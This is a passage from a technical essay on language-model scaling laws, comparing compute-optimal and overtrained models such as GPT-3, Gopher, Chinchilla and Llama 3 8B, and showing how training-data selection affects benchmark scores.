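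### What the 2020 rule would have cost

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger estimate, a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7 for the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule to DeepMind's. A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a change in method or data reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. The estimate is for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper uses as the level of a notable model in 2023.

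Their method is close to the calculation above. They take DeepMind's loss formula as true, work out the parameters and tokens that the 2020 rule prescribes for a budget, and compare the resulting loss with that of the best split. The gain changes with the budget, because the 2020 rule puts more and more of the compute into parameters. Here is their calculation at three budgets, together with the same calculation using Epoch AI's constants:

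| Training compute | Tokens per parameter under the 2020 rule | Gain, DeepMind's printed constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 23 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 0.2 | 11 | 5.5 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2020 rule and DeepMind's rule recommend almost the same model size, so a researcher who tested both at that scale would have found no reason to prefer either. The rules diverge only for larger models, where a mistake wastes more compute.

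Gundlach and colleagues use DeepMind's printed constants, which explains part of the gap between their factor of 3.7 and the 1.6 for GPT-3. The rest arises because their factor assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, which prescribes about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens at GPT-3's budget. OpenAI chose a model a third of that size and trained it on three times as much text, which avoided most of the wasted compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many developers followed, so their figure is not evidence of what the change in rules caused. When a model's parameter and token counts are known, it is better to calculate the waste directly than to apply their factor.

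### From loss to test scores

The formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. The difference is 0.026, or 1.3%, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

Part of the explanation is that most of the total loss is E, which no model can reduce. The 0.026 difference is large relative to the reducible part, which is 14% lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher. A well-split model needs 2.3 times as much compute to reach Chinchilla's predicted loss as to reach Gopher's.

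The loss is also an average over every token, including the commas and half-finished words that both models predict equally well. A difference of 0.026 makes the correct token about 2.6% more probable on average. If the whole improvement fell on one token in a hundred, such as the names and dates that exam questions ask about, the correct token would be about 13 times as probable in those places. Nobody has measured how the improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla was distributed, but it was surely not uniform.

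The real difference in loss was probably also larger than the formula predicts. The formula gives a 1.3% improvement for Chinchilla, but the measured improvement was at least 2.7% on each of the 19 parts of the Pile. The formula covers only the effect of the split, while the measurement also includes the effects of Chinchilla's better optimiser and any test passages that leaked into its training text.

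The way a test turns probabilities into points also affects scores. On a multiple-choice question, a model usually gets the point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any of the other three. Raising that probability from 5% to 15% typically earns nothing, while raising it from 28% to 32% can earn the point. Scores therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They stay near guessing at first, rise steeply when the right option is close to overtaking the others on many questions, and flatten out when only hard or faulty questions are left. Gopher's 60% on MMLU was well above guessing and well below the experts' score, so it was plausibly on the steep part of the curve.

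Developers who want to predict scores often work in two stages, from compute to loss (or to the probability of the correct answer), and from there to accuracy. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the errors of the two stages compound, and that it is better to fit accuracy directly. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they use:

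−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, Gopher's rescaled score is 0.47 and Chinchilla's is 0.57.

The team at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and scored the models on 12 tests. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was half a point on SciQ (science questions) and 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

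For models with different splits, Krajewski and colleagues replace the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β, which is DeepMind's formula without E. They drop E because they assume that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy, though they note that faulty questions can make this impossible. The average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included models with 160 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than any used for the fit.

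These predictions are good, but they require a series of smaller models from the same developer, trained on the same text. Someone with only a compute figure for a single model cannot fit A and α.

Different abilities may also have different best splits between parameters and tokens. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) tests this by searching, at each compute budget, for the split with the lowest loss on a dataset that represents one skill, instead of on general text. It compares factual question answering with writing code, two skills that the researchers suspected of scaling differently. DeepMind found slightly different exponents on GitHub code, but this is only weak evidence of a difference between skills, because those runs changed the training text as well as the test. If the best splits do differ, a model could be badly undertrained for one skill and close to optimal for another,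 and a factor such as GPT-3's 1.6 would be an average over both.

### Differences that the split does not explain

On HellaSwag, the four models finish in the order that the formula predicts. GPT-3 scored 78.9%, Gopher 79.2%, MT-NLG 80.2% and Chinchilla 80.8%. Chinchilla also beat MT-NLG on Winogrande, BoolQ and LAMBADA, although MT-NLG had almost half as much compute again. (MT-NLG was ahead on PIQA, by 0.2 points.)

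GPT-3 and Gopher don't fit the pattern nearly as well. Their predicted losses differ by only 0.009, so one would expect similar scores with Gopher slightly ahead. Hoffmann and colleagues list these results, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (5 examples in the prompt) | 43.9 | 60.0 |
| BoolQ (no examples) | 60.5 | 79.3 |
| Winogrande (no examples) | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| LAMBADA (no examples) | 76.2 | 74.5 |
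| Natural Questions (no examples) | 14.6 | 10.1 |
| TriviaQA (unfiltered, no examples) | 64.3 | 52.8 |

Gopher leads GPT-3 by 16 points on MMLU and trails it by 11.5 on TriviaQA. Both tests depend heavily on knowledge, so it is hard to tell from this table which model has more of it. Gopher's MMLU lead over GPT-3 is twice Chinchilla's lead over Gopher, although the predicted difference in loss is only about a third as large.

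Some of this may come from how each developer ran the tests. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that GPT-3's reading-comprehension scores on RACE are not comparable with theirs because the prompts had a different format, and the same could be true of other tests. But different prompts are unlikely to explain large differences in both directions.

The training text is a better candidate, and Jurassic-1 gives some evidence for it. This model's predicted loss is also within 0.009 of Gopher's, a difference of about 0.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues list both models' bits per byte, a measure that doesn't depend on prompts, on 16 parts of the Pile. Jurassic-1 did better on seven parts, Gopher did better on eight, and they tied on one, but some of the gaps were much larger than the formula predicts. On chat logs from Ubuntu's technical support channels, Jurassic-1's figure was 21% lower than Gopher's (0.857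 against 1.090). On old books from Project Gutenberg, it was 36% higher (0.890 against 0.656).

Jurassic-1 had probably seen more text like the chat logs, and Gopher had probably seen more books. Two such models can have similar overall averages even when their abilities in any one area differ widely. The waste factor compares a model with a better-split version of itself, trained on the same text by the same people, so it does not predict how the model will compare with another developer's.

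### How far to trust the formula

DeepMind's formula requires an accurate parameter count for each model, but the published counts are ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 DeepMind models from their published dimensions. None matched the size DeepMind published. The differences averaged 7.4%, and the largest was 15.2%. A slightly different way of counting the attention parameters reproduced 44 of the 50 published sizes, though it is unclear why DeepMind would have counted that way.

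None of the fit's five constants changed significantly with any of the three sets of sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

Schaeffer and colleagues then introduced larger errors on purpose. When they multiplied every model's size by the same factor, the best ratio rose or fell but stayed the same at every budget. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters for every model distorted the results more. With changes of up to 40 million parameters, about the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio changed with the budget. Leaving out the embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

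Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's advice is robust. That conclusion is fair for the errors they tested, but all their fits use the same formula and the same runs, so the fits can't show whether the formula has the right shape.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that it doesn't. In DeepMind's formula, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is small or large. The researchers, who work at Meta, examined several hundred training runs and found that text and parameters help each other: raising both lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a power:

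L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. On their two main datasets, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45.

They tested both versions on a public collection of runs called Farseer. They fitted the formulas to the cheaper runs and predicted the 112 most expensive ones:

| Tokens per parameter | Average error, DeepMind's formula | Average error, with the extra exponent |
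|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 7 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 to 40 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 56 to 158 | 1.9% | 0.4% |

Errors of 1.5% to 3.5% are larger than the whole predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, which is 1.3%. If the formula is off by the same amount in the same direction for both models, the error cancels out in the comparison. But Videau and colleagues find that the errors have opposite signs in different corners of the data, so the errors for an undertrained model and a well-split one could easily differ in sign.

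The new formula has not clearly replaced the old one. In the data Epoch AI recovered from DeepMind's runs, the best k was 0.77, much closer to 1, and the gain in accuracy was small and mixed. When Videau and colleagues held out DeepMind's largest models, with about 16 billion parameters, the old formula's predictions of the losses of those models were off by 1.2% on average and the new one's by 1.3%. They suspect that part of the difference between datasets comes from how well each developer tuned the learning rate and batch size. Both formulas also have to extrapolate to reach Gopher, which is 17 times larger than the largest model in DeepMind's data, and MT-NLG, which is 33 times larger.

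Extrapolation can also change the recommended split. When DeepMind's formula is fitted to the Farseer runs and extended to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it gives about 380 tokens per parameter. The new formula gives 20 to 40, as do two estimates that Videau and colleagues made without assuming a formula. On Videau and colleagues' own runs the trend was the opposite, with the new formula giving more tokens per parameter as compute grew.

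The five runs that the Epoch AI team set aside had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute, and nobody knows why. The corrected formula describes only these runs badly, but MT-NLG, with 0.5 tokens per parameter, is close to them, so its true waste could be well above 2.9. GPT-3 and Gopher are further from those runs. The formula doesn't justify a second decimal place, but it is reasonable to say that GPT-3's split wasted somewhat less than half its compute and Gopher's wasted about half.

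## Allowing for small models trained very long: the Llama series

GPT-3 and Gopher had too few training tokens for their size. Since 2023, many developers have instead trained small models on far more text than the compute-optimal split calls for. Meta's Llama models are a well-documented case. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

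Researchers call such a model overtrained because the developer could have reached a lower loss with the same training compute. The developer deliberately accepted a higher loss to get a model that is cheaper to run.

### Training cost and running cost

A model in use only makes predictions. It needs the forward pass but not the backward pass, so each token takes 2 operations per parameter instead of 6. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens and later processes S tokens for its users (their text and its replies together), its lifetime compute is about:

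6ND + 2NS

Running the model has used as much compute as training it once S reaches 3D. A smaller N reduces the compute for both, and the developer can make up for the lost quality by raising D, which increases only the training compute.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated how far to take this. They fix the loss they want and use DeepMind's loss formula to find all the pairs of N and D that reach it. Then they look for the pair with the lowest lifetime compute. Their condition for the best pair can be rearranged as:

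A/N^α = (β/α) × (B/D^β) × (1 + S/3D)

With S = 0, this is the ordinary compute-optimal split. As S grows, more of the remaining loss should come from the parameter term, so the best model is smaller and trains longer. No general formula gives N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solve for them numerically.

In one of their examples, the developer expects users to put 5 trillion tokens through the model:

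| | Best for training alone | Best for training and use |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 52 | 199 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Compute in use (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Lifetime compute (FLOP) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²³ |

The developer saves 16%. The two models have the same predicted loss, but the smaller one takes 15% more training compute, so someone judging by training compute would expect it to be slightly better.

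The first column has 52 tokens per parameter rather than 20 because Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, a 30-billion-parameter model needs about 580 billion training tokens to divide compute well between model size and data. For the same 5 trillion tokens of use, the best replacement has about 14 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion training tokens, and saves about 30%.

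Counting money instead of operations favours small models even more. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating a reply, because the model produces the reply one token at a time. They price 17.5 billion requests, which again come to about 5 trillion tokens. The cheapest model has 8.58 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, about 1,400 per parameter. It cuts the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million, although it takes more than twice the training compute of the 30-billion-parameter model. The 1% is at the low end of what they report for real systems, and a developer who used chips more efficiently when generating replies would choose fewer training tokens per parameter. The developer also has to guess the demand before training starts.

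### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta said it built the first Llama models to keep running costs low. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, report that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after training on 1 trillion tokens, five times what DeepMind's rule recommends for a 10-billion-parameter model.

Their 13-billion model, also trained on 1 trillion tokens, took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, for a model less than a tenth of the size. It did better than GPT-3 on most tests (scores in per cent):

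| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| ARC, easy questions (school science) | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| Natural Questions (no examples) | 14.6 | 20.1 |
| MMLU | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| RACE-h | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 |

LLaMA 13B's better split of compute between model size and training data isn't enough to explain its lead over GPT-3. The corrected loss formula predicts a loss of 2.049 for LLaMA 13B and 2.009 for GPT-3, so GPT-3 should still have been ahead. After adjusting for its poor split, GPT-3 is equivalent to a well-split model trained with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times the equivalent for LLaMA 13B. Something else more than closed that gap. Meta could draw on three years of improvements in model design, and it used different training text.

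The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, shows the effect of the training text more clearly, because it splits compute between parameters and tokens in nearly the same way as Chinchilla. It beat Chinchilla by between 1.0 and 3.4 points on all five common-sense and reading tests for which Touvron and colleagues list both scores, but scored 63.4% on MMLU to Chinchilla's 67.5%. They suspect the cause is too few books and academic papers. LLaMA had 177 gigabytes of these, while DeepMind and Google had up to 2 terabytes of books. They suggest this could also explain why Gopher is so far ahead of GPT-3 on MMLU but not on other tests. Nobody at Meta tested the explanation by adding the books, but it fits both results.

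In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained every model size on 2 trillion tokens. They report that the training loss still showed no sign of levelling off, even for the 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 286 tokens per parameter. From Llama to Llama 2, MMLU scores rose from 35.1% to 45.3% for the 7-billion model and from 46.9% to 54.8% for the 13-billion model.

The 7-billion model was trained on twice as many tokens as its predecessor. By the formula, the extra tokens lower its loss by 0.019, or about 7% of the reducible part. But Meta also cleaned the text more thoroughly, changed the mixture, used the most factual sources more often and doubled the length of the passages. We can't tell from the published scores how much each of these changes, including the extra tokens, contributed to the 10-point gain.

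### Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 went much further, and Meta knew how far it was from the optimum. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company repeated DeepMind's IsoFLOP experiment on its own text, with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. It found that the optimal number of training tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the optimal model size on this trend was 402 billion parameters, and Meta built its flagship with 405 billion.

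Scaling that recommendation down to the 8-billion-parameter model's training compute, with the same exponent, gives about 59 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The 8-billion model is about a seventh of that size. Meta says it trained its smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal, and that they perform better than compute-optimal models that take the same compute to run.

The calculation from the previous section, applied to Llama 3 8B with the corrected constants, goes like this:

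1. Training compute is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.4 times Gopher's.
2. The parameter term is 0.173 and the text term is 0.032, so the predicted loss is 2.022. Gopher's is 2.000.
3. A well-split model with the same predicted loss has about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens, and takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.
4. Llama 3 8B therefore used about 5.5 times as much training compute as its predicted loss required.

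On this reckoning, Llama 3 8B should be slightly worse than Gopher. It is clearly better. Here it is beside the other models, with compute in units of 10²³ FLOP:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute of a well-split model with the same predicted loss | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 67.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | 149 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 35.1 |
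| LLaMA 13B | 77 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA 65B | 21 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 154 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 1,875 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 69.4 |

The last score needs a discount. It belongs to the version of Llama 3 8B that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, while the other scores belong to models straight out of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Tuning can raise MMLU by itself. When Touvron and colleagues briefly tuned LLaMA 65B on instructions, its score went from 63.4% to 68.9%. Taking the same 5.5 points off Llama 3 8B leaves about 64%, which is still above Gopher. (The real discount could be larger, because Meta also used its 405-billion model to improve the smaller ones during post-training.)

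Models with similar predicted loss can score very differently even when both come from Meta. Llama 2 13B has a predicted loss of 2.030, almost the same as Llama 3 8B's, but its MMLU score is nearly 15 points lower, or about 9 points lower after the discount.

Errors in the formula's text term can't explain the result. That term is only 0.032, and setting it to zero, as if Meta had trained on infinite text, lowers the predicted loss to 1.990, which is still higher than Chinchilla's 1.974. If the formula is right about size, no amount of DeepMind's text would bring a model with 8 billion parameters level with Chinchilla. That size is also within the range DeepMind tested, since its runs included models with up to 16 billion parameters. So the explanation is probably something the formula leaves out.

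Meta attributes the gains mainly to better and more varied data and to more training, and says the design of the model hardly changed. About a quarter of Llama 3's training tokens were mathematics and reasoning, and 17% were code. Llama 3 also has a new tokenizer, which averages 3.94 characters of English text per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same compute processes 24% more text. Some of the MMLU gain could also come from contamination, because the questions had been public since 2020 and Llama 3's training text runs to the end of 2023.

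A little well-chosen text can raise a small model's score substantially. In one experiment, Meta gave Llama 3 8B the training questions from the mathematics test GSM8K at the end of its training, and its performance on other GSM8K questions improved by 24.0%. The same treatment made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. In the actual training runs, Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of this final phase.

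The comparison is good evidence that text and methods improved between Gopher and Llama 3, but it doesn't measure by how much. DeepMind's constants describe DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so 2.022 is a prediction for a model that nobody trained, and 5.5 is only a rough estimate of the penalty from Meta's overtraining. Text rich in exam material could also raise MMLU scores without lowering the average loss on DeepMind's text. The direct test would be a model with about 59 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of Llama 3's text, but the family doesn't include one.

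### When compute alone seems to work

Training compute alone, regardless of how it was split between model size and training data, would have predicted Llama 3 8B's score quite well. The model took slightly more compute than Chinchilla and slightly less than Llama 2 70B, and its tuned version scored close to both.

Guo (2024), in *More Compute Is What You Need*, proposes as a general rule that performance depends mostly on compute and hardly at all on how the developer divides it between model size and training data. He cites the match between Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B. As further evidence, he plots open models from several developers, including the Falcon, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi families. Their bits per character, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, decrease along a straight line as compute grows by more than three orders of magnitude.

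A less surprising explanation for that line is that developers lengthened training and improved their text over the same years, so the models with the most lopsided splits also tend to have the best text, and the two effects partly cancel. DeepMind's and Meta's IsoFLOP experiments avoid this problem by varying only the split, and both show that the split matters. Meta also found that the loss curves become flatter around their minimum at larger budgets, so a model slightly off the best size performs almost as well. Guo acknowledges that his rule leaves out data quality, and doubts that the rule holds at extreme ratios.

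Training compute alone can give a fair estimate of a model's capability when its training text, and the way its compute was split between model size and amount of text, are typical for its period. The estimate will be too low for a model with recent text and a balanced split, and too high for a small model trained for a very long time on ordinary text.

### Scaling laws at high ratios

Most of the training runs behind DeepMind's formula used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, and the longest used 500 billion tokens in total. Llama 3 8B was trained on 30 times as many tokens as that longest run.

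To find out what happens at high ratios of training tokens to parameters, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They used 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and never repeated text. Only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000, and no model with more than a billion parameters went beyond 500.

The loss kept falling throughout. Harm de Vries had earlier suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could not catch up however long it trained. Sardana and colleagues found no sign of such a limit. The average score over a wide set of tests also kept rising and followed the loss closely.

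They then fitted DeepMind's formula several times, adding longer runs each time. E, the loss that no model can remove, was 0.17 when they used only runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter and 1.45 when they used all the runs. The lower value implied that enough parameters and text would remove almost all the loss. Sardana and colleagues conclude that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of very long training.

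If this also applies to the corrected constants, the predicted loss of 2.022 for Llama 3 8B is too low, and better text and methods must account for even more of the model's performance. But the evidence comes from a few dozen small models, and none of the fitted curves described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

Sardana and colleagues also grouped their runs by tokens per parameter and plotted loss against compute for each group. The lines were nearly parallel from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter. The penalty for keeping to a high ratio therefore stays fairly steady as models grow, so a series of overtrained models can still be predictable. They describe a similar result from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which covered about 100 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found reliable scaling laws from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B's ratio is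 about three times the top of that range.

### Fine-tuning after very long training

All of this concerns the model as it comes out of pre-training. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good replies. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse, even though the model before fine-tuning keeps getting better. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

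Springer and colleagues' main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, which is more tokens per parameter than Llama 3 8B. Its developers published copies saved at different points of training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these copies on the same data, choosing the best learning rate for each. After tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human preferences, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a test of school science. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training had brought no lasting benefit.

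The damage began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, and varied by task. When Springer and colleagues trained the model to handle images, the damage affected some of its older abilities but not its image score.

The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is weak reassurance for larger models, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter. If the effect depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model would show it at about 17 trillion tokens, which is not much more than Llama 3 8B was trained on.

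Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the saved copies are also flawed as evidence, because they all come from one run in which the learning rate was falling. Later copies therefore differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in number of training tokens. To remove this difference, they trained their own models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

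They then disturbed the finished models, either by adding random noise to the parameters or by fine-tuning. Under the same amount of noise, or with the same learning rate in fine-tuning, the models with longer pre-training lost more of what they had learned. More pre-training text at first improves the disturbed model despite this growing fragility, but if the disturbance is large enough, further text eventually makes the model worse. Lower learning rates delay the damage, though they can also keep the model from learning the new task properly. Even with the learning rate tuned for each model, very long pre-training led to worse results on two of the six fine-tuning tasks.

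Springer and colleagues offer a theory based on a much simpler network with only linear layers. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Each new feature improves its predictions but also makes it more vulnerable to noise. Later features are weaker, so the harm eventually outweighs the benefit. For a network of width d and noise of size γ, this happens once the new feature's strength σ is below 2dγ². Real language models are far more complicated, so the theory shows only that the effect can arise from ordinary learning.

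Later work points to the learning-rate schedule as part of the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, find that lowering the learning rate during pre-training leaves the model in a sharper minimum, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss more, and that the model then forgets more in fine-tuning. This matters for Springer and colleagues' controlled experiment, which made its runs comparable by ending each one at a learning rate of zero but did not remove the decay.

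Developers could try pre-training without learning-rate decay, as in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). One of its experiments trains 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens, about 2,000 per parameter, and compares learning-rate schedules before and after fine-tuning. A model trained without decay may perform worse at the end of pre-training but better after fine-tuning.

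## Allowing for the selection of training text

Llama 3 8B did much better than predicted from its parameter and token counts, and better training text was a likely cause. Researchers can measure the effect of the text by training models of the same size, on the same number of tokens, with the same settings, and changing only the text. The training compute is then identical, so any difference in scores that is larger than chance comes from the text. Comparing models from different developers can't isolate this effect, because the models' designs and training methods also differ.

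### How web pages become training text

Most training text comes from the web, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers turn it into a training set in about five steps:

1. Extract the readable text from each page's code, leaving out menus and other boilerplate.
2. Apply simple rules that drop pages which are not in English, come from adult sites, repeat themselves or have few lines ending in punctuation.
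3. Remove copies and near-copies.
4. Score the remaining pages with a classifier (a small model trained to recognise a certain kind of text) and keep only the best.
5. Mix the result with other sources, such as Wikipedia, books and code.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the early steps one at a time. They trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on each version of the text and averaged the scores. Better extraction and basic rules both clearly improved the scores. Three further rules of their own removed 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

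Removing copies was less straightforward. They used MinHash, which computes 112 numbers from the five-word sequences on a page. The chance that two pages agree on any one number equals their similarity s, the share of their sequences that they have in common. MinHash sorts the numbers into 14 groups of 8 and counts two pages as copies if they agree on a whole group, which happens with probability:

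1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

That is 77% for pages that are 75% similar, but only 5% for pages that are 50% similar.

When Penedo and colleagues removed copies across all 96 snapshots of the web in their collection, the text hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed. It contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, perhaps because few sites copy such pages. Removing copies within each snapshot separately worked better, and left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

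### The steps with the largest gains

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, ran 416 experiments on text from Common Crawl. Their main score averages 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. These are some of the changes they measured:

| Step | Parameters | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1.4 billion | a better extractor in place of Common Crawl's own text files | 20.7 | 24.1 |
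| Classifier | 1.4 billion | the best of seven ways to select pages, added to rule-filtered text | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Classifier | 6.9 billion | better examples of good text for the classifier to learn from | 37.5 | 41.0 |
| Mixing | 1.4 billion | Wikipedia, books, code and other sources added to weakly filtered web text | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| Mixing | 1.4 billion | the same sources added to strongly filtered web text | 31.1 | 29.9 |

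Extraction mattered slightly more than the classifier for the small models, but the classifier matters far more for larger models and tests of knowledge. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens each. The model scored 27.4% on MMLU, close to guessing, when its training text was prepared with extraction, rules and some removal of copies, but no classifier. It scored 52.8% with Li and colleagues' classifier.

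That classifier is very simple and looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half random web pages and half examples of what they wanted. The best examples were instructions with replies and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. Using Wikipedia as the example gave a score of 35.7, below the 36.9 they measured for RefinedWeb, a public dataset made without such a classifier. They also found that human judgments of quality helped little in choosing pages.

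Keeping only the top 10% of documents worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. The result is a dataset called DCLM-Baseline.

To build their FineWeb-Edu dataset, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value to school pupils. They specified school pupils so that the ratings wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier on these ratings, applied it to 15 trillion tokens and kept the 1.3 trillion that scored at least 3.

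They then trained two sets of 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each. With FineWeb-Edu, scores rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion tokens to match that score. Since the models were the same size, FineWeb-Edu gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 8 on MMLU.

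### Fixed-compute comparisons of larger models

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, compared datasets at a larger scale. Their team at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which is about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP for each model. Web text made up 73% of the tokens and varied between models. The other 27% stayed the same. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

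| Web text | MMLU | ARC, hard questions | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 48.0 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 53.4 | 47.0 | 76.3 | 79.7 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 53.0 | 50.7 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 59.0 | 52.9 | 76.6 | 80.1 | 60.1 |

The MMLU scores differ by 16 points although the training compute is the same. That is as large as the difference between GPT-3 and Gopher. (The two Nemotron-CC datasets also contain text that a model rewrote, so not all of their advantage comes from selection.)

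Which dataset performs better can depend on the experiment. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model, compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM-Baseline at 350 billion tokens each. FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA but worse on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. Su and colleagues found the reverse on MMLU, possibly because the two teams trained different models or posed the questions differently. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM-Baseline kept most of the strengths of both.

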